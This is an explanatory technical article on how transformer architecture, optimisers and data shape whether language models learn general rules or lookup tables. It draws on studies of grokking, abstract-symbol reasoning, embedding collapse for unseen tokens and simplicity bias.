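# How transformer architecture affects whether language models learn rules or lookup tables

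## What separates a rule from a lookup table in a trained network

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It has an architecture, which is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, and a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a body of examples. In a large network, many different settings of the weights match the same examples about equally well, and a network that matches them perfectly may be working as either a lookup table or a rule. A lookup table stores input-output pairs and has no way to work out the output for a new input. A rule is one computation that works for many inputs, including some that weren't in the training data.

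### Lookup, rule and explanatory relation

Addition modulo 97 illustrates the difference. It adds two whole numbers from 0 to 96 and subtracts 97 if the sum is 97 or more, so 60 + 50 gives 13. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible pairs, so a table with that many entries can list every answer. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of this kind with some entries left blank, which they compare to solving a Sudoku. Each number appears as an arbitrary symbol, without digits or order, so the network can learn about a number only from the equations that contain it.

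*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses 1,882 pairs for training and the other 7,527 for testing in its version of the task. A network that has only stored the 1,882 training answers is a lookup table and has to guess on the test pairs, with a one-in-97 chance of getting each one right, while a network that has learned to add gets them all right.

A rule can work on new cases without capturing the operation. Suppose a network had learned only that order doesn't matter, and answered 50 + 60 by recalling 60 + 50. This rule would be right whenever the network had memorized the reversed pair, which with this split happens for about a fifth of the test pairs. But it would work just as well for multiplication or x² + y², so it contains nothing specific to addition.

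An explanatory relation is a rule stated in the quantities that generate the data. Here the quantity is each symbol's place on a cycle of 97 steps, and the relation is that the places of the inputs a and b add up to the place of the answer c. Someone who knows this relation can also answer other questions, such as which b takes a given a to a given c. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) quotes the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who wrote in 1943 that a mental model has "a similar relation-structure to that of the process it imitates". A model can predict without having such a relation. For example, a curve through a planet's past positions can forecast the next one, but it doesn't explain the orbit because it contains no force.

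A table can reveal only so much about the process that generated it. Modulo 97, every non-zero number is a power of 5, so multiplying two of them amounts to adding their exponents modulo 96. If each number is renamed as its exponent, the multiplication table modulo 97, without zero, becomes the addition table modulo 96. Power and colleagues point out that a network that receives only arbitrary symbols cannot tell the two apart. So "explanatory" can only mean having the right structure, whatever the symbols are called.

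### Inductive bias and why every learner has one

Training on 1,882 pairs leaves 7,527 blanks. There are 97 to the power 7,527 ways to fill them, and all of these agree with the training data, so the data don't determine which one the network learns. That depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favor some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. The notion goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (2025) defines it logically, as the smallest set of assumptions needed to deduce the learner's prediction from the training data and a new input.

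Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, recount the best-known version of the "no free lunch" theorems of the 1990s: averaged over all possible ways of labelling a set of items yes or no, every learner gets 50% of the unseen items right. This is because each labelling under which a guess about an unseen item is correct has a twin with the same training data that differs only on that item, so the same guess is wrong. A learner that beats 50% on some labellings must therefore do worse than 50% on others.

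Goldblum and colleagues don't dispute the theorem, but they think it averages over data sets that are mostly unlike real ones. They measure the complexity of data by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Nearly all possible data are incompressible by this measure; at most one bit string in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself. An arbitrary table with 9,409 entries and 97 symbols takes about 62,000 bits to write down, whereas the addition table takes a line of code. Real data sets are much more like the addition table, so a learner biased towards compressible answers will do well on them. The team found this bias in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which generated simple number sequences with exponentially higher probability than complicated ones. Randomly initialised language models showed it too, so at least part of the bias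 exists before training.

Training may not be able to find a rule even if it is short on paper, because how simple a rule is for a transformer depends on how the transformer computes. Power and colleagues also tried x³ + xy² + y modulo 97. Their transformer memorised the entries it was given but never learned to predict the missing ones within its training budget, even when trained on 95% of the table.

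### The parts of a transformer

The design comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The input is a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₙ, which in a language model are words or fragments of words, and in the arithmetic task are the symbols of an equation. The network first turns each token into a vector, the token's embedding E(xᵢ), and adds a position encoding P(i):

zᵢ = E(xᵢ) + P(i)

Without the position term P(i), the network would have little information about token order. The original 2017 transformer fills P(i) with sines and cosines of the position i at many frequencies, and later models use other schemes.

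Next comes attention, which moves information between positions. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from each vector by multiplying it with three learned matrices:

qᵢ = W_Q zᵢ,  kᵢ = W_K zᵢ,  vᵢ = W_V zᵢ

The dot product of one position's query with another's key gives a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values, multiplied by a fourth matrix:

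αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d),  headᵢ = W_O Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the dimension of the key vectors. In a language model, position i can use information only from itself and earlier positions. Each layer runs several heads in parallel and adds their outputs. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that the four matrices affect a head's output only through two products. W_QᵀW_K determines which positions the head takes information from, and W_O W_V determines what it passes on.

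The feed-forward layer then transforms each position separately:

FF(z) = W₂ ReLU(W₁z + b₁) + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the entries of the vector it produces are the hidden units. Both steps add their output to their input instead of overwriting it; this is the residual connection. Many models also apply layer normalisation (LN) before each step. It shifts and rescales a vector to mean zero and variance one, followed by a learned scale and offset, and helps to keep the training of large networks stable. A full layer is then

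uᵢ = zᵢ + Attentionᵢ(LN(z)),  zᵢ′ = uᵢ + FF(LN(uᵢ))

After the last layer, softmax(W_out zᵢ) gives a probability for every possible next token. The loss L is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave the token that came next. Gradient descent repeatedly computes how L changes with each weight and moves all the weights θ a small step in the direction that lowers L: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the step size.

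The transformer of Power and colleagues had two layers, four heads per layer and about 400,000 weights besides the embeddings. That is more than 40 weights per entry in the modulo-97 table, so a lack of capacity does not force it to find a rule. The transformer's formulas also allow a lookup table. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, show how to write one into a feed-forward layer by hand, for inputs coded in bits. Each row of the table gets its own hidden unit, which equals 1 when the input matches that row and 0 otherwise, and W₂ holds the answers. The 1,882 training pairs therefore need 1,882 units. Any other pair activates none of them, so the output is zero regardless of the right answer.

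The same kind of layer can also add. Yang and colleagues compute x + y exactly with four units, as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y). Two more units handle the wrap-around, since 97 × [ReLU(x + y − 96) − ReLU(x + y − 97)] is 97 when the sum reaches 97 and zero when it doesn't. Six units can therefore replace the whole table. This comparison somewhat understates what the rule requires, because x and y are magnitudes here, while the network in the experiment starts from arbitrary symbols and would first need embeddings that put them in order. Both solutions fit inside the architecture, and training has to arrive at one of them or some mixture.

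### Four sources of bias

The architecture, the optimiser, the data and the objective all influence whether a network learns a rule or a lookup table, and experiments often vary more than one of them at once.

Architectures differ in how much they reuse weights. In a fully connected layer every connection has its own weight, and Battaglia and colleagues call the resulting bias "very weak", since nothing the layer learns about one part of the input carries over to another. A transformer applies the same matrices at every position. Elhage and colleagues found that a transformer with a single attention layer and no feed-forward layers amounts to a set of tables listing how likely one token is after another, or after a pair of tokens that need not be adjacent. They found induction heads only with two attention layers. These are circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and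 predict whatever followed it, which is a rule because it works for any token. Power and colleagues suspect that architecture also affected their results. In their experiments, x + y took less data to learn than x − y, perhaps because a transformer can easily learn a symmetric operation by ignoring the position encodings.

The optimiser is the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that it deserves as much attention as architecture. They trained a small network (not a transformer) on three image tasks in succession, from the same starting weights, with different optimisers. With Shampoo, an optimiser that takes account of how weights interact, the network's internal representation used fewer dimensions, and the network forgot less of the earlier tasks. This shows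 that the update procedure alone can change the kind of solution a network learns, though the experiment did not directly test rules against lookup tables. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) describes a similar effect in financial forecasting, where different optimisers produced different functions with statistically indistinguishable test losses. In the arithmetic task, weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, more than halved the number of examples that Power and colleagues needed, compared with most of the other adjustments they tried.

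Gradient descent may also favour rules because networks learn them faster. Every example that a rule covers strengthens it during training, while a stored answer is strengthened only by its own example. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* makes this argument, drawing on work by Saxe and Sodhani, and adds that a network may learn the rule and still memorise some examples.

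The strength of that push depends on the data. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), the training sequences came from a varying number of Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. When there were enough different chains, the network learned a method that also worked for new chains, without going through a memorising stage first. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) reports a similar theoretical result by Kawata and colleagues, in which a transformer trained on varied data develops an induction head, while one trained on uniform data learns a shortcut based on position that fails on new kinds of input.

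The training objective determines what counts as an error. Next-token training scores a network only on sequences that occur in the training data, so the network's behavior on other sequences doesn't affect the loss.

### Why a low test loss does not settle the matter

In the modulo-97 task, test pairs expose a lookup table because no pair occurs twice. Test sets for language models are usually less revealing because they come from the same distribution as the training text. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) showed how much such a test can miss in *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*. They trained transformers on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb. Two rules define these strings: the counts match, and no a comes after a b. The team then gave the transformers openings that broke the second rule, such as abaa, and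 checked whether the completed strings still obeyed the first.

Such openings have probability zero in the training distribution. The loss is an average over that distribution, so how a network continues these openings doesn't affect it, even with unlimited data. Two networks can therefore have identical losses but continue them completely differently, which is why their behaviour on these openings is called non-identifiable.

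The experiment confirmed this. With ordinary training, the networks kept the counts equal in 43.7% of cases, at a test loss of 0.0215. A second group, trained with an extra loss term rewarding unequal counts on rule-breaking openings, kept them equal in 0% of cases, at a loss of 0.0223. A third group, with a term rewarding equal counts, reached 83% at a loss of 0.0199. Because the researchers deliberately trained the second and third groups towards these outcomes, the result shows that such networks exist, but not how often ordinary training produces them. Even with ordinary training, however, the rate ranged from 34% to 63% across 20 random seeds, with hardly any difference in loss. Untrained networks scored zero, and Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias. Their experiment does not separate the architecture's contribution from the optimiser's.

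Reizinger and colleagues give a second argument for cases where hardly any sequence has a probability of exactly zero, as may be true of real text. It concerns in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They start from a model that provably has this ability and swap its two most probable answers, but only on sequences that have the form of such a prompt. The altered model no longer learns from the examples. However, long prompts of this form are so rare in the training distribution that the difference in loss between the two models shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows.

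Telling a rule from a table requires an out-of-distribution test, which uses kinds of input absent from training, such as new symbols or longer sequences. Davidovich and Ringel (2026) formalize this test in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*. By their definition, a transformer has captured a task if, after training on problems up to some size T₀, it stays accurate at any larger size T with a number of extra examples that grows only as log(T/T₀). Each doubling of the size therefore requires the same small number of extra examples, far too few to fill in a new table. The definition allows these examples because attention spreads thinner over longer inputs, so even a correct rule may need some recalibration.

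By this standard, their transformers captured sorting and the induction-head task, and on average a simple form of string matching. They failed at finding shortest paths, solving maximum-flow problems and parsing a context-free grammar. Davidovich and Ringel also proved that transformers of unlimited width, which can in principle represent any function, cannot capture tasks whose required computation grows faster than roughly T³, or T² under a further assumption. This bound explains the failure at parsing, but not the failures at shortest paths and maximum flow, which require little enough computation to fall within it.

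## Proofs that attention can learn relations between unseen symbols

Symbols that never appeared in training make a clean out-of-distribution test. In 1998 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that trained neural networks do not learn relations between symbols, and so cannot apply those relations to new symbols. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, proved that this criticism holds for a standard kind of fully connected network but not for transformers. Their proofs concern what networks learn through gradient training, which is a stricter requirement than what they could represent.

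### Template tasks

A template is a string with placeholders called wildcards, written here as Greek letters. Replacing each wildcard with a symbol gives a concrete input. Different wildcards must receive different symbols, and no wildcard may receive a symbol that already appears in the template. For example, the template ααβST can produce QQRST, but not QQQST, where α and β would both be Q, or QQSST, where β would be S.

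In a template task, every string made from a template has that template's label. The training data are generated by picking templates and filling in their wildcards at random. A network solves the task if it gives nearly the right label to every string that matches one of the templates, even if the string's symbols did not appear in training. One task uses tiny programs: "α=1; β=−1; print(α)" has the label +1, and the same program ending in print(β) has the label −1. The training programs use lower-case variable names, and the test programs use upper-case ones. Some word problems and psychometric tests, such as Raven's progressive matrices, also fit the format.

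The simplest case is the same/different task, which labels αα as +1 and αβ as −1. Suppose the training set labels AA and BB as +1, and AB and BA as −1. A lookup table with four rows fits this set perfectly. The test strings are CC and CD.

To see what would carry over to unseen symbols, we can write each symbol as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that symbol's place and 0 everywhere else. Stacking the vectors of a string gives a matrix X with one row per position. The entry in row i and column j of the product XXᵀ is 1 if positions i and j hold the same symbol, and 0 if they don't.

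| String | First row of XXᵀ | Second row of XXᵀ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA (training) | 1 1 | 1 1 | +1 |
| AB (training) | 1 0 | 0 1 | −1 |
| CC (test) | 1 1 | 1 1 | +1 |
| CD (test) | 1 0 | 0 1 | −1 |

The comparison matrix XXᵀ depends only on which positions hold the same symbol, so CC has the same matrix as AA, and CD has the same one as AB. Any function of XXᵀ that fits the training strings must therefore get both test strings right.

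Attention can easily compute such comparisons. Its score for positions i and j is zᵢᵀW_QᵀW_K zⱼ, leaving aside the scaling factor. If W_QᵀW_K were the identity matrix and the embeddings were perpendicular unit vectors, the scores would be the entries of XXᵀ (ignoring position encodings). For AA, the second position would then have a score of 1 with both positions, and the softmax would give them weights of 0.5 each. For AB, the scores would be 0 and 1, and the weights 0.27 and 0.73. The weights for CC and CD would be the same as for AA and AB, respectively. If the head passes on position information, later layers can use its output to distinguish the two patterns.

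### Why fully connected networks fail

A fully connected network reads the whole string as one long vector. With an alphabet of A, B, C and D, the string AA becomes 1000 1000, CC becomes 0010 0010, and CD becomes 0010 0001. The first layer has one column of weights for each of the eight coordinates, and the gradient for a column is proportional to the input's value at that coordinate. C and D never appear in the training strings, so their coordinates are always zero and their columns keep their random starting values, apart from any weight decay, which shrinks them all in the same way.

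Swapping the columns for C and D in the second slot only gives a network that is exactly as likely an outcome of training as the original, because the starting values all come from the same distribution. The swapped network responds to CC as the original responds to CD. Across random initialisations, the outputs for CC and CD therefore have the same distribution, and so the same average, a. The expected squared error is at least (a − 1)² on CC and at least (a + 1)² on CD. Whatever a is, one of these bounds is at least 1, the error of a network that always outputs 0.

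More training strings don't help, because they don't change the columns of unseen symbols. The result holds after any number of training steps, for both Adam and plain gradient descent, and for networks whose internal features change a great deal during training. Boix-Adserà and colleagues state it for templates made only of wildcards, with enough unseen symbols to fill them. The result concerns averages, so a particular trained network may well give different outputs for CC and CD, but chance determines which output is higher. Fully connected networks can approximate any continuous function, so suitable weights exist, but training does not find them.

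A transformer uses the same embedding for a symbol at every position, so C and D can't be swapped in one slot alone. Swapping them changes both slots and turns CC into DD, which has the same label.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) proved a similar gap on another task, where the network has to pick out a few relevant tokens, in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot*. They showed that a one-layer transformer learns the task by gradient descent and also handles input lengths absent from training. Their lower bound for fully connected networks holds in the average case, whereas earlier work had covered only the worst case.

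### What the theorem for transformers guarantees

For transformers, Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved a bound on the error for any string x that matches a training template z, including strings made up entirely of new symbols:

|f̂(x) − f*(z)| ≤ C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

Here f̂(x) is the network's output, f*(z) is the correct label and n is the number of training strings. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ − exp(−cn). The constants c and C depend on the task and the network's settings.

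The first term reflects random noise in the labels, which averages out as n grows. The second depends on ρ, the diversity of the symbols, which is one divided by the highest probability that any one symbol appears in the wildcards of any one template. If a template has w wildcards and all m symbols are equally likely, ρ is m/w, so the same/different task with 100 symbols has ρ = 50. If one symbol fills a wildcard in half the strings of some template, ρ is at most 2, however large the alphabet. Both n and ρ must grow for the bound to approach zero. With a fixed alphabet, more training strings do not reduce the second term, and halving it takes four times as many symbols.

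The proof assumes that only the last layer is trained and every other weight stays at its random starting value. Training then finds the best weighted sum of fixed random features. The result depends on the data only through a kernel K(x, x′), which measures the similarity between two strings. When two strings have no symbol in common, their similarity depends only on which templates they come from. In the same/different task, such pairs therefore have only three possible similarities: K(AA, BB) for two "same" strings, K(AB, CD) for two "different" strings, and K(AA, BC) for one of each.

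In a fully connected network, K depends only on how many positions of the two strings hold the same symbol. That count is zero in all three comparisons, so the three numbers are equal. CC and CD then have the same similarity to every training string, and the fitted function gives them the same output. In a transformer the numbers differ, even when the attention weights are random. A random head gives similar scores to positions with the same symbol and unrelated scores to positions with different ones, so the features depend on whether a symbol repeats. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that, for any set of templates that don't overlap and almost any settings, the matrix of these similarities is invertible. It follows that, when the symbols are diverse enough, the output for CC is roughly the average label of the training strings that came from αα.

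The model applies a rule to symbols, since one computation covers every possible name, but it treats templates more like entries in a lookup table, with one stored answer for each pattern in the training data. The theorem gives no guarantee for patterns absent from training.

The theorem also describes an idealised network, with a single layer of unlimited width, a cosine in place of the usual ReLU, and training only in the last layer. Generalisation in this setting must come from the architecture, since no induction head or other attention circuit can form. When the team trained only the last layer of a real transformer, the model generalised to new symbols but needed more examples and more passes through the data than a fully trained one. The theorem does not explain this advantage of full training.

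The constants may also be large. Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on 10 to 10,000 of the tiny programs, and the models began to generalise well only at sample sizes the researchers considered very large for such a simple task. They drew the variable names for n programs from an alphabet of n symbols, so n and ρ grew together, and the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

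Guan and Bradic (2026), in *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*, extended the result to classification with the logistic loss and found that ρ is too coarse a measure. Accidental overlap disturbs the ideal solution, as when two training strings both happen to contain the symbol A. With 100 equally likely symbols and two wildcards per string, about 4% of pairs of strings overlap. The damage depends on which strings overlap as well as how many. In one example, the templates αβα and αββ are each filled with the same four pairs of symbols: ab, ac, db and dc. In a simplified calculation, half of the 16 comparisons between the two templates contain an error. The errors have opposite signs and cancel in every row and column, so they do far less harm than one would expect from their number. Two training sets with the same ρ can therefore generalise differently. This theory, too, covers only one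 layer with frozen features.

### Making comparison easier

The proof relies on the comparison matrix XXᵀ, which suggests a way to reduce the data requirement. Boix-Adserà and colleagues made this matrix more prominent by replacing W_QᵀW_K in each head with W_QᵀW_K + aI, where I is the identity matrix and a is one extra trainable number. The change adds a(zᵢ·zⱼ) to the score of positions i and j, which raises the score when both positions hold the same symbol. An ordinary transformer can also learn such a term, but only by adjusting many separate entries of W_Q and W_K. On several template tasks, the modified transformer needed about a tenth as much data.

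The team also tried the idea on ordinary text, together with a second modification, bI, that helps with copying. They trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, from scratch on Wikipedia articles. The changes added 288 weights, two for each head, to the model's 117 million. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, fell from 64.00 to 60.46 on a small collection of articles and from 16.83 to 16.40 on a larger one. These reductions of about 6% and 3% are modest, and they don't show that the model relied more on relations between symbols.

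A network may also learn the bonus by itself. In pretrained GPT-2, several heads had unusually large values on the diagonal of their query-key product, much as if someone had added aI. This model also did better than a randomly initialised one when both were trained to distinguish αβα from αββ. Boix-Adserà and colleagues suggest that the diagonals may be the reason, but they did not remove them to check.

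### Copying a symbol that training never used

The answer in these tasks is a number, but a language model has to answer with a token, which makes new symbols harder. The simplest example is copying, where the template and the correct output are both α. The model is trained on A→A, B→B and C→C, then tested on D→D.

Transformers with large embeddings fail to copy unseen symbols. With only one token in the input, the attention weight is always 1, so the head multiplies the token's embedding by W_O W_V. Early in training, the examples change W_O W_V only in directions built from the embeddings of A, B and C. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so these changes barely affect the output for D. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that as the embedding dimension goes to infinity, the rate at which the test loss initially falls approaches zero, while the training loss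 still falls at a steady rate. In their experiments, copying also got worse as the embeddings grew.

They fix this by replacing W_O W_V with W_O W_V + bI, where b is again one trainable number per head. The head can then pass on b times the embedding it attends to. Because all symbols share b, training on examples with A, B and C also raises it for D, and the test loss on D falls from the start. Both proofs cover only the first moments of training.

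Guan and Bradic tested the two modifications separately and together in one-layer transformers with frozen features. aI mattered most for telling αβα from αββ. bI mattered more, especially with little data, for naming the majority symbol in a string of three, where the output is itself a symbol. Using both worked best on each task.

Being able to copy new symbols is not enough when a problem contains several of them. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, trained ten-layer transformers on logic problems such as "If A then B. A. B?", with the reasoning steps written out. They held back 100 tokens for testing. A standard transformer failed when a problem contained any of these tokens, because it had learned never to produce them. The team then added copy attention, a variant of bI with its own attention heads. With enough different symbols in the training data, the model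 could handle a problem with one new symbol, but it failed when all the symbols were new, however diverse the training data.

Lazić and colleagues trace much of this failure to the output layer, which stores one vector Wᵢ for each token. For two tokens i and j that never occur as answers, they proved that each step of gradient descent with weight decay satisfies

‖Wⱼ − Wᵢ‖ (new) ≤ (1 − λη + ηr²p) ‖Wⱼ − Wᵢ‖ (old)

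Here η is the step size, λ is the strength of weight decay, r is the largest possible length of the feature vector that the output layer receives, and p is the highest probability the network assigns to either token on any training example. As training goes on, p shrinks. Once r²p is smaller than λ, the factor in brackets is below 1 and every step pulls the two vectors closer together. These models also use the same vectors as input embeddings, so the network can hardly distinguish the new symbols in its input either. With AdamW, a common optimiser, the team observed the collapse even without weight decay, provided the last layer had layer normalisation. Weight decay therefore can't be the whole cause, and the lemma does not cover this case.

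The team restored generalisation by preventing the collapse, either freezing the embeddings at their random starting values or resetting them every 100 steps. Models with copy attention then solved problems made up entirely of new symbols, provided the training symbols were varied enough. The theorem of Boix-Adserà and colleagues assumes frozen embeddings, so the collapse cannot happen in its setting. But frozen embeddings are a poor choice for a general language model, which benefits from storing what it learns about each word.

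Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models show signs of the same collapse. Google deliberately left 99 tokens in their vocabulary unused. In the smallest model, with one billion weights, the embeddings of these tokens have an average cosine similarity of 0.78, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. In the largest, with 27 billion weights, the figures are 0.24 and 0.01. When Lazić and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest model on logic problems, it reached 90% accuracy in under 500 steps with letters or adjectives as symbols, but took about 5,000 steps with the unused tokens. The collapse may not explain the whole difference, because the model had also already seen letters and adjectives many times.

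Another approach is to design the model so that the symbols' names don't matter. *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence* (2024) introduced embeddings that let a model accept additional symbols after training, for example to handle logical formulas with four variables instead of two. *Names Don't Matter* (2026) goes further, with a transformer that processes one copy of the input for each interchangeable symbol. In the copy for C, every C becomes a token meaning "this symbol" and every other interchangeable symbol becomes a token meaning "another symbol". In that copy, CC becomes "this, this" and CD becomes "this, another", while in the copy for D, CD becomes "another, this". Renaming the symbols only reorders the copies, and the network combines them without regard to order, so its answer provably stays the same up to the renaming. The designer has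 to declare in advance which tokens are interchangeable, which is easy for variables in a formula but much harder for words in ordinary text.

### Whether relations require attention

Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, accept the mathematics of the failure proof but dispute what it shows about fully connected networks, because they object to its input format. In practice, a network first converts symbols into embeddings, using the same embedding matrix at every position. The shared matrix makes it impossible to exchange C and D in the second slot alone, so the proof no longer works, for the same reason that it doesn't apply to transformers.

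They then tested such a network, with four hidden layers and no attention, on the same/different task. They trained it on pairs made from half of the symbols and tested it on pairs made from the other half. Its accuracy was clearly above chance once the full set exceeded about 500 symbols, and nearly perfect beyond about 4,000. The proof therefore separates networks that share embeddings across positions from those that don't, and sharing embeddings doesn't require attention.

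Tong and Pehlevan also found tasks on which fully connected networks did better than transformers. In one, the network is given five points on a circle and has to choose the one nearest to a sixth. The fully connected network reached a lower loss for the same amount of computation, and it still worked when the circle changed size, whereas the transformer's performance soon broke down. Neither network worked on points in scrambled order after training on ordered ones. The inputs are coordinates in a plane, so the task doesn't test arbitrary new symbols. The networks also had unlimited fresh training data, and Tong and Pehlevan expect transformers to have the advantage when data are scarce.

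High accuracy on new symbols leaves open how the network achieves it. With thousands of training symbols, a new embedding might simply lie close to a familiar one, and the network could give the familiar answer without comparing the two inputs at all. A later study, Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, looked inside the network to find out. It starts from a solution with four hidden units. Let s and s′ be the sums of the entries of the two embeddings. The four units compute

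f = |s + s′| − c|s − s′|

and the network answers "same" if f is positive. For two identical symbols the second term vanishes, so f is positive. For two different symbols, a large c makes f negative most of the time: the probability is (2/π) arctan c, or about 94% for c = 10. In the weights, this solution has a recognisable form. Units that favour "same" treat the two inputs identically, and units that favour "different" treat them with opposite signs.

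Whether training finds this solution depends on how far the network's features move from their starting values, which Tong and Pehlevan controlled through the output scale and learning rate. When the features moved a lot, the weights took on the predicted form. An approximate calculation gives about 97% accuracy on new symbols after training on only five, regardless of the embedding dimension d, and simulations agreed closely. When the features hardly moved, the network needed far more symbols. The researchers proved that this number grows no faster than the square of d, and their simulations were consistent with that.

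A network without attention can thus learn to compare symbols, but to do so efficiently it has to build the comparison during training. The transformer in the theorem of Boix-Adserà and colleagues, which has embeddings of unlimited dimension, doesn't have to. It generalises even though its attention weights never change, because even random attention heads respond to repetition.

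## The preference for functions that small input changes leave alone

Random attention heads respond to repeated symbols, but random weights also create a more general bias. On strings of bits, a transformer with random weights usually computes a function whose output rarely changes when one input bit changes. This bias works against random lookup tables, and even more strongly against some very short rules.

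### Sensitivity

The sensitivity of a function f at an input x is the number of single-bit changes to x that change the output. Average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all 2ⁿ inputs of length n:

s(f) = (1/2ⁿ) Σₓ s(f, x)

With five bits there are 32 inputs, and the average can lie anywhere from 0, for a constant function, to 5.

| Function of five bits | Average sensitivity | Reason |
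|---|---|---|
| Copy the first bit | 1 | Only the first bit matters |
| Majority | 1.875 | 20 of the 32 inputs split 3 to 2, and flipping any of the three bits on the winning side reverses the result |
| Random table | 2.5 (expected) | A neighbouring input has a different label half the time |
| Parity (is the number of ones even or odd?) | 5 | Every flip changes the answer |

The gaps widen with input length. At 40 bits, copying still has an average sensitivity of 1, while a random table averages 20 and parity 40. A bias towards low sensitivity therefore steers a network away from random tables, which is desirable. But it also steers the network away from parity, which is more sensitive than a random table even though it can be written in one line of code.

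### Random weights as a prior over functions

The volume argument explains how an architecture could cause such a bias without help from the optimiser. Suppose we draw all the weights at random, note which function the network computes, and repeat this many times. Each function f then has a probability P(f), which is the share of the weight space that it occupies. If we keep only the draws that fit a training set S, Bayes' rule gives

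P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) for every f that fits S, and 0 for all others.

P(S) is the same for every f, so if two functions fit the data and one occupies a thousand times the volume of the other, a random draw is a thousand times as likely to pick the larger one.

Networks learn through gradient training, not by guessing weights at random. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate that the chance of drawing weights that behave almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a very small language model, is about one in 10 to the power 360 million. The argument therefore also requires gradient training to arrive at functions in roughly the same proportions as guessing would.

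*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) offered early evidence for this step. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested it on a larger scale in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks on the same data and counted how often each labelling of the test items appeared. The counts closely matched an estimate of what random sampling would give, even though the estimated probabilities ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude. Changing the optimiser or the batch size had smaller effects. However, they tested only fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, not transformers.

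Later evidence is mixed. Peleg and Hein guessed weights until a network fitted up to 32 images, and the resulting networks generalised worse than those trained by gradient methods. Estimates from larger training sets had suggested the opposite. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They took small image networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1 and estimated how many weight settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy. As the training set grew from 30 to 600 images, gradient training's advantage over random sampling generally shrank. The optimiser seems to matter most when data are scarce, but the network's structure can also make it matter. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proved, for a simplified model called matrix factorisation, that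 the volume argument fails when the network is wide compared with its depth.

Scherlis and Belrose found that networks that generalise badly occupy smaller neighbourhoods in weight space, as the argument predicts. They still think the strongest form of the argument, that training samples networks exactly in proportion to volume, is probably false. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that solutions that are small individually can fill a large volume if there are many of them, which limits what measuring single neighbourhoods can show. For transformers, the second step is largely an extrapolation from other networks, so experiments that train transformers directly are stronger evidence.

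### Transformers against recurrent networks

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) reports an early set of such experiments, comparing transformers with LSTMs. An LSTM is an older recurrent design that reads its input one token at a time and updates a memory after each one.

The first experiments used untrained networks, mostly on 20-bit strings. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, transformers clustered at very low sensitivity much more than LSTMs did. With the smaller starting weights that people use in practice, both had low sensitivity, though the transformers' was somewhat lower.

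Next they trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels, which a network can only memorise because there is no rule to find. Both began with low-sensitivity functions and moved to more sensitive ones until they fitted every label, but the transformers ended at much lower sensitivity. So even when a transformer memorises, it tends to learn a smoother function between the memorised inputs than an LSTM does.

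The last set of experiments used sparse functions, which depend on only a few of the input bits. For each of ten tasks, the team picked five positions in a 50-bit string, assigned a random label to each of their 32 possible settings, and then flipped 10% of the training labels. The transformers recovered all ten functions perfectly. The LSTMs fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, and stayed below 75% accuracy on new strings. The transformers also learned the parity of four hidden bits out of 40, while the LSTMs stayed near chance. But only the LSTMs learned the parity of all 40 bits.

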